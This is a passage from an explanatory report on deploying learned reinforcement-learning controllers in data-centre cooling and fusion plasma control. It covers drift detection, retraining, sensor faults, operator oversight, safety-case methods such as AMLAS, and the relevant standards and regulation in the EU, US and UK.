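Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but the savings it quotes are still from the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling. At Equinix, a data-centre company, a learned model makes small changes to the airflow on live equipment and repeats those that save energy, according to the company's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026). Learned cooling control is therefore in regular use, but the public evidence still comes mostly from pilots and short trials. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy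 Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) similarly finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms.

### How a frozen policy fails quietly

Luo and colleagues saw several kinds of change. Deposits reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. During the experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that carries out the controller's commands.

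A frozen policy responds to new readings, but it does not adapt when the relationship between the readings and the physical system changes. Suppose the water tank's thermometer drifts until it reads 2 °C too high. The controller keeps the reading at 60 °C, so the water is at 58 °C, but the log shows the temperature on target. The only sign of the drift is that the heater runs at 19% power instead of 20%.

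BCOOLER came to depend on a sensor error. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the shared sensor, so BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, a frozen policy would keep setting the chiller to 47 °F and the water would exceed the limit. If the shared sensor was the faulty one, the water was already too warm, and the limit check would not have detected it.

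### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector compares live data with records of normal operation and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The simplest kind measures how far current readings are from their usual values, so it would miss the tank's faulty thermometer, which shows the usual 60 °C.

Other detectors predict the next reading from the present one and the command. At 60 °C and 19% power, a model of the healthy tank predicts that the temperature will fall by 0.02 °C in a minute. The reading stays at 60 °C, but an error that small looks like noise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up such errors:

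$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the prediction error and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary errors. With $k = 0.01$ and an alarm level of 0.5, the drifted thermometer sets off the alarm after 50 minutes, if noise averages out.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and walking. They tested the detectors on noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that set off an alarm when the detector is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The researchers measured the delay at a different setting, at which about 5% of normal steps set off an alarm.

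| Detector | What it measures | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | How unusual the change between two steps is, predicted forwards and backwards | 12.8% | 11 |
| DEXTER | Patterns in recent readings | 20.6% | 46 |
| PEDM | Prediction error of an ensemble | 22.0% | 13 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of an ensemble's predictions | 34.5% | 27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the usual readings | 38.5% | 53 |
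| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation of the readings | 50.5% | 183 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast nearby paths separate | 82.9% | 225 |

CUSUM probably did badly because this version added up deviations in the readings instead of prediction errors, and the readings also vary in normal operation. The researchers recommend a version of their new method, ACTI, that predicts only forwards, because it was about as accurate and raised alarms sooner.

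In a building controlled at one step every five minutes, even the best rate, 12.8%, would mean about 37 false alarms a day. If 1% of steps were faulty, only 7% of alarms would be real, and operators might reasonably start ignoring them. Averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using single steps made ACTI more accurate but added about four steps of delay. Detection after 11 steps would take just under an hour in a building, which is soon enough for a fouled chiller, but it would be too late for the fastest vertical drifts at TCV.

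The four faults in this comparison don't include slow drift, the change that matters most in a cooling plant. The researchers left it out of the main ranking because they couldn't produce it reliably in every task. Their earlier benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), included it on the simulated lander. The best detector for sensor noise raised an alarm almost immediately. For gradual drift, the fastest took 81 steps on average, and PEDM took 326 of the 334 steps available. PEDM took 323 steps when readings arrived late, and it never raised an alarm for a fault that affected only the main engine.

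PEDM was so slow partly because the researchers had set its alarm threshold at the highest score seen in normal operation. This avoids false alarms, but many faults score below the threshold. In the later tests, which used a lower threshold and faults that were easier to detect, PEDM raised an alarm after 13 steps.

Published results can also overstate how well a detector works. In the later study, the scores of eight of the 15 detectors changed over the course of a run even when there was no fault. A test that compares scores before and after a fault would count this change as successful detection. Mittag and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each faulty step with the same moment in a normal run.

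A detector also flags unfamiliar inputs whether or not they are dangerous. The first hot week of the year would be outside the training data of a policy trained in spring, but the policy might still work well. An alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate, or to return to the old rules, than to shut down the plant.

### Updating the policy in service

Retraining lets a controller adapt to changes in the plant. Amazon retrained its policies every quarter, and BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data collected. BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues list software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons, along with the additional data.

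Daily retraining adapts slowly to changes when old data stays in the training set. A day yields about 300 samples and a month about 10,000. If a technician recalibrates a sensor after a month, about 97% of the data used in the next day's retraining still reflects the old calibration. Using only recent data would speed up adaptation but leave fewer examples to learn from. At DIII-D, upgrades also made old records misleading.

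Each update also resets the test record. Fifty-nine days without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that a version breaks its limits on fewer than 5% of days, but a version that runs for only one day can't provide that evidence. Engineers have to rely instead on the training procedure and on automatic checks of each new version. Luo and colleagues averaged the scores from their engineering tests and relied mainly on that average to decide whether to install a new model. A model can score well on average while getting one relationship badly wrong, so requiring a minimum score on each test would be safer. Keeping the last good version ready to reinstall would also limit the damage from a bad update.

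Learning in service also needs some experimentation. About 14 of BCOOLER's commands a day, or 5%, are exploratory. Without them, its records would gradually become as uninformative as those of the old rules. If engineers retrain a detector along with the policy, the detector can learn to treat a slow fault as normal. A fixed set of records from a freshly serviced plant would give them a baseline.

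Networks that train for a long time on changing data can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Retraining from random weights avoids this but takes more computation, and resetting only some of the weights is a compromise. The three-month trials are too short to show whether loss of plasticity would affect a cooling controller over several years.

### Sensor faults and tampering

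Plant data contain many ordinary faults. Luo and colleagues found missing values, impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value and mismatched units. Automatic checks caught many of them and filled short gaps with recent readings. The team noticed other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

Small errors matter most where the policy responds steeply. If the tank's heater power changes by 50 percentage points per degree, a thermometer error of 0.1 °C changes the power by 5 points. With many sensors, the errors can add up. If each reading is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $g_i$ is the change in the command per unit change in reading $i$, the command changes by at most about

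$$|\Delta u| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

TCV's policy used 72 magnetic signals. If all of them had equal influence, independent random errors of typical size $\varepsilon$ would usually shift a command by about $\sqrt{72} \approx 8.5$ times the effect of one error, while errors of that size that all pushed the command the same way would shift it by 72 times that effect. Training with random noise therefore gives little protection against someone who can alter many readings at once.

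Robust training exposes the policy to the worst errors instead of random ones, as Shi and colleagues did when they retrained their walking robot. It protects only against the kind and size of error used in training, so a stuck sensor or a new form of attack can still make the policy fail. It can also make the policy respond less strongly to real changes, which may be unacceptable when the controller is operating near its limits.

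Restricting access is often simpler than making the policy robust. Cui and colleagues explain that Amazon left its operators to enter the settings partly because connecting the policy to the command system would also give access to more critical settings, which could disable a rooftop unit completely. Google's local checks also help, because they still apply if the cloud software sends a bad command.

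*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives broader advice to owners of critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies list risks that include process models drifting over time and people bypassing safety processes. They encourage owners to assess whether they need AI, establish clear governance, keep people in the decision process and monitor the AI's performance continuously. Monitoring has to include independent measurements, because a drifted sensor can make a failing controller appear to work well.

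### What operators can still do

Keeping a person in the process doesn't ensure that the person understands the controller. Amazon's operators see each recommended setting with its estimated savings, but they can't tell from the savings why the setting is right. Luo and colleagues had BCOOLER predict over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand. They also regularly compared its decisions with those of the old rules, which helped them understand its strategies and find the faulty limits.

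These are useful aids for engineers, but neither team reports testing whether they help operators. A direct test would ask operators to predict the controller's next command in a given situation, with and without the explanation. It should include cases where the controller is wrong, because an explanation that only increases trust could make operators slower to step in.

When Google's operators carried out each recommendation themselves, a person considered every change. Direct control removed both the work and that check. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them over time, and operators who rarely run a plant by hand get less practice for when the controller fails. Cooling operators already supervised automatic rules before they had learned controllers, so they may lose less skill than operators who had run a plant by hand. The bigger change may be that they can't read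 a network the way they could read the old rules.

Alternating days between the learned policy and the old rules, as in the BCOOLER trial, could limit both problems. Operators would regularly practise the handover, and engineers could keep comparing the two and see whether the policy's advantage was gradually shrinking. If the policy saves 10% and the old rules run one day in ten, the average saving falls only to 9%.

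## Arguing that the system is safe: safety cases, standards and law

An owner may be satisfied with a learned controller after comparing it with the old rules for a few months, but a regulator or an insurer will usually want written reasons for believing it is safe. Engineers can set these out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

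A safety case starts with a claim, which for the water tank might be that the water never exceeds 70 °C, whatever the policy does. The argument is that a separately wired thermostat cuts the heater's power within a minute of the water reaching 65 °C, and the heater can warm the water by at most 2 degrees in that minute. The evidence consists of tests of the thermostat and a measurement of the heater's power. The assumptions are that the thermostat stays in the water, that no single fault disables both it and the heater's power switch, and that nobody fits a bigger heater. If an assumption stops being true, the claim no longer follows, even if all the test results are still correct.

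### The York argument for reinforcement learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched a safety case for RL systems. Habli works at the University of York and Bragg worked at the missile manufacturer MBDA. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and engineers first have to define the system, its environment and what counts as acceptable. Four sub-claims support it:

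- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a penalty, the change introduces no new hazard.
- If a safe change isn't possible, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state keeps at least a minimum level of safety, perhaps with reduced functions.

The first two sub-claims depend heavily on the reward and the cost, because these shape what the system learns. Bragg and Habli warn that an overly protective choice of reward and cost can remove most of RL's benefit, while a lenient one can greatly increase the risk. Restricting what the system may try can also stop it from learning which actions are dangerous. They compare the system to a child who learns not to touch a hot surface by being hurt once. A simulator lets the system make such mistakes harmlessly, but the safety argument then has to cover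 the sim-to-real gap.

Monitoring is also difficult because accident records arrive too late. Engineers need leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident, and choosing them requires some understanding of how the policy behaves. Failing safe can be hard too. If a car is travelling too fast for a driver to take over, it may be safer for the controller to keep driving for a while. Bragg and Habli also ask who decides which risks are acceptable, given that the people affected may disagree.

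Bragg and Habli give no evidence for any of the argument's sub-claims. Much of the argument concerns systems that keep learning in service. The second sub-claim matters for a frozen policy only when engineers install a new version, but it would have come up every day for BCOOLER, the cooling controller that retrained daily. Bragg and Habli also discuss the possibility that an RL system could update its own safety case as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". A fault in such a system could corrupt the safety evidence as well as the system's behaviour.

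The reward supports less of the argument than this structure suggests. In the safe-RL tests by Tomilin and colleagues, a fixed penalty kept policies within their limit in only half the settings. A reviewer can learn from the reward what the designers wanted, but needs measurements of the trained policy to know whether it behaves that way.

### AMLAS and its version for RL

By 2021, York researchers had developed a more detailed method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). They designed it for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Its six stages are setting the scope, translating the system's safety requirements into requirements for the network, managing the data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it, and developers return to an earlier stage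 when a requirement isn't met.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to RL. A single command to a machine is rarely safe or unsafe by itself, so the requirements have to cover sequences of commands, whereas an engineer can check an image-labelling network one image at a time. The policy's own actions generate the training data, so developers have no fixed dataset to inspect. They instead check whether the simulator reproduces the machine's dynamics, covers the conditions of use and supplies the inputs the real sensors would.

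The data stage produces three plans, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification. The developers can't see the verification plan while they build the system. They record the reward function in a development log. After deployment, engineers log each fault and the sequence of states before it.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones.

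| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verifiers started it near the obstacle, where it missed two requirements. It had also passed when checked with a formal model built from 5,000 further trials, probably because the model averaged over all starting positions. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage and revising the plans.

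The evidence for the earlier pass was weak. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could still be about 58%, below the required 60%. By the same reasoning, the 57.6% result doesn't prove that the true rate is below 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the test results include only averages. Many missions could take well over 20 steps even with an average of 16.

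The paper also contains two errors that would matter in a safety case. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle, and the formal properties swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Both are probably misprints, since the trained vehicle usually avoided the obstacle. But a reviewer who has only the documents can't tell whether the code contains the same errors, so someone has to check the code against the documents.

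Developers can also write a safety case after building the system. Imrie and colleagues cite a 2024 example for a learned component on a small Quanser car, which applied three of the AMLAS stages after the component had been built. This takes less work, but nobody can then rule out that the verification plan was shaped by what the policy happens to do well.

### A safety case for a plasma-shape controller

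Suppose the top claim is that a learned shape controller causes a damaging disruption in no more than one shot in 1,000, on one experimental tokamak and within a stated range of plasmas. The table divides this claim into five parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | How well engineers can support it today |
|---|---|---|
| The written limits cover everything that could damage the machine | A hazard review by physicists and coil engineers, and a record of the rewards tried | Partly: at TCV, nobody had ruled out the use of coils that strained the machine until a policy did it |
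| In simulation, the policy stays within the limits throughout the range | New runs in every operating region and searches for failures, using the exact version to be installed | Fairly well: the main cost is computing time |
| The simulator predicts the machine closely enough | Real shots repeated in the simulator, including disturbed plasmas | Poorly: no group has shown which simulator errors matter |
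| A fallback takes over while it can still recover the plasma | Handovers from plasmas that are already drifting | Poorly: experiments have concentrated on handing control to the policy |
| The policy and the machine stay as they were when tested | Records of versions, wiring and calibration, with new tests after each change | Well for a frozen policy, but every retraining restarts the tests |

The third and fourth sub-claims are the hardest to support. The third requires the simulator to be accurate where control of the plasma is nearly lost, and researchers have little data from there because they try not to run the machine that way. The fourth depends partly on the third, since engineers would normally use the same simulator to calculate which plasmas the fallback can recover. One simulator error could therefore make both the policy and the fallback look safer than they are. Engineers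 could get independent evidence by deliberately disturbing plasmas on the real machine and recovering them, starting with small disturbances.

### Requirements and weights

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. In established practice, engineers identify a hazard, write a requirement to prevent it, and break that into smaller requirements until each one corresponds to a piece of the design and a test. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the code that meets it, and any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

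An engineer can trace a requirement for damping fast movements to the derivative gain in a PID controller, but can't trace a requirement to a particular weight in a policy network. A requirement may have its own term in the reward, but that term shows only what training encouraged. Changes are also harder to manage, because retraining can alter every weight and the old test results then no longer apply, even to requirements that stayed the same. In a PID controller, an engineer can alter one gain and repeat the tests that depend on it.

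EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe learned behaviour. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) goes further and calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. It describes the agency's replacement, learning assurance, which requires evidence about how developers trained the system and a definition of the conditions in which it will operate. For a tokamak, that definition would include the plasma pressures, shapes and sensor errors covered in training.

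### When a protective layer can carry the claim

Engineers can also avoid the problem by making the safety claim about a simpler protective layer, which they can certify by established methods. That layer keeps the plant safe, and the policy is responsible only for performance. The tank's thermostat works this way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, as one of its three subjects is the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

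The approach can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose 59 clean shots show that the policy gets into trouble in at most one shot in 20, and 149 successful rescues show that the layer fails in at most one case in 50. Together, these bounds imply a bad outcome in at most one shot in 1,000. That takes 208 tests instead of about 3,000, although the combined confidence may be only 90% because either bound could be wrong. The rescues also have to start from the states in which a failing policy would leave the plasma, and testers won't have observed any of those states in 59 clean shots.

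A protective layer can't support the claim that the system is safe if it can't bring the system to a safe state in time, as in a hard skid, or if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the policy. It can also miss dangers that don't correspond to any single limit, such as slow wear on a coil.

The layer can also be called on too often. Suppose it fails once in every 1,000 interventions. A cautious controller that needs one intervention a year would see one failure in 1,000 years, while a policy that gets more reward by running close to the limits, and needs one a day, would see a failure in less than three years. Sometimes the protective action itself causes the damage, as in the early shutdown at TCV.

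The argument is therefore much stronger for a building's cooling plant than for an elongated plasma.

### Standards for functional safety and aviation

The 2024 ISO/IEC document is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period for ISO/IEC's committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to every type of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and gives details on machine learning. That includes RL, but the scope statements do not single out RL or continued learning.

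Aviation has moved further towards rules written for learned systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal addresses supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves RL for a later extension. The draft may also exclude systems that keep learning during operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to a secondary summary, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*.

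RL appears in EASA's less formal guidance. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds RL and also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. A concept paper helps developers prepare for future rules but doesn't provide a route to certification. The agency also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. This is consistent with the X-62A flights, where an automatic system backed up the safety pilots.

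### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed those duties. National Law Review reports that the date for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI embedded in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

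The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that saves fan energy in an office therefore wouldn't normally qualify, but one that runs a town's water pumps could, even if its designers wanted only to save electricity.

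The Act is unclear about two kinds of case. The first is a controller that could wreck a machine without hurting anyone, as a tokamak controller might. The definition mentions danger to property, but the exception for optimisation software mentions only health and safety. The second is a policy with a protective layer, because the definition doesn't specify whether to judge the policy's failure with that layer working or without it. An owner could argue that a policy behind a good layer endangers nobody, so the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to it.

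The Act applies regardless of training method, so it covers RL but has no rules specific to it. Its requirements for training data suit supervised learning better, because a policy trained in a simulator has no fixed dataset to inspect. If a system continues to learn after deployment, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Batch retraining within fixed limits might qualify, but it would be hard to specify in advance how an open-ended learner will change.

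Most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to robots and other machinery, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Instead, the European Commission has to add requirements for AI to the separate Machinery Regulation.

### Fusion machines in the US and the UK

US law doesn't treat a fusion machine as a nuclear reactor. These machines use no uranium or plutonium fuel and can't sustain the neutron chain reaction that defines a fission reactor, as World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) explains. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided in 2023 to regulate them under its rules for radioactive byproduct material, and its *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) proposed the detailed changes in February.

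According to Orrick's *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026), the framework focuses on the radioactive materials rather than the machine "as a complex engineered system", so it has little bearing on how engineers trained a controller or whether it keeps learning. A controller would matter to the regulator mainly if its failure could release tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel, or other radioactive material. The owner would be largely responsible for dealing with a disruption that ruined the machine but released no radioactive material.

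States will do much of the licensing. According to Mondaq's *Fusion update NRC publishes proposed regulatory framework for fusion machines*, 39 states license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, and 38 of them have authority over the category that covers fusion. Tennessee's fusion rules took effect in June 2026. On 31 August the state announced a licence for Type One Energy, the first since the NRC published its proposal, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). The company plans to build a stellarator, which confines plasma mainly with external coils and is much less prone to disruptions than a tokamak. The licence is therefore a poor guide to how a state would review a tokamak's control system.

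In the UK, the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion facilities from the nuclear site licences that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators oversee fusion facilities under general law. Operators must reduce risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable, so they would need to justify using a learned controller whose failure could hurt someone. The law has no specific provisions for RL or continued learning.

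In either country, a fusion company's own safety committee or insurer may therefore be the most demanding reviewer of a learned controller.

### Reward Reports and incident reports

A safety case is easier to check when the designers have recorded their choices, for example in the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of the proposal, describes these as documents that designers keep updating after deployment. At TCV, such a report could have recorded why the team stopped the policy from controlling some coils, so that a later team would know not to reverse the change.

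The proposal also distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the ordinary response to measurements, such as opening a valve when water gets too warm. Behavioural feedback is the change in the policy as it learns from results. Exogenous feedback is the effect on systems outside the one the designers had in mind, for example when hundreds of buildings learn to shift their electricity use to the same cheap hour. A conventional safety case for one building could easily miss exogenous feedback.

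Much less is public about how deployed controllers fail. The published accounts leave out Amazon's live results and how often PACMAN's checks stopped a bad command at DIII-D. BCOOLER's developers were unusually open, but a company that abandons a pilot has little reason to write about it.

Unreported failures distort the statistics. Suppose 100 plants try a learned controller, ten have a serious failure, and only the other 90 publish their results. A reader who applied the formula from the testing section to those 90 results would conclude that at most 3.3% of plants have such failures, a third of the true rate.

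The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but other engineers may never see the reports. Providers don't have to report near misses in which a fallback worked, though these would show how often policies need one. A useful public report would give the version of the policy, the measurements and commands leading up to the event, what the protective layer did, and whether the simulator could reproduce the failure. Most of this is already in the control system's logs, so the main obstacles are commercial secrecy and legal liability.
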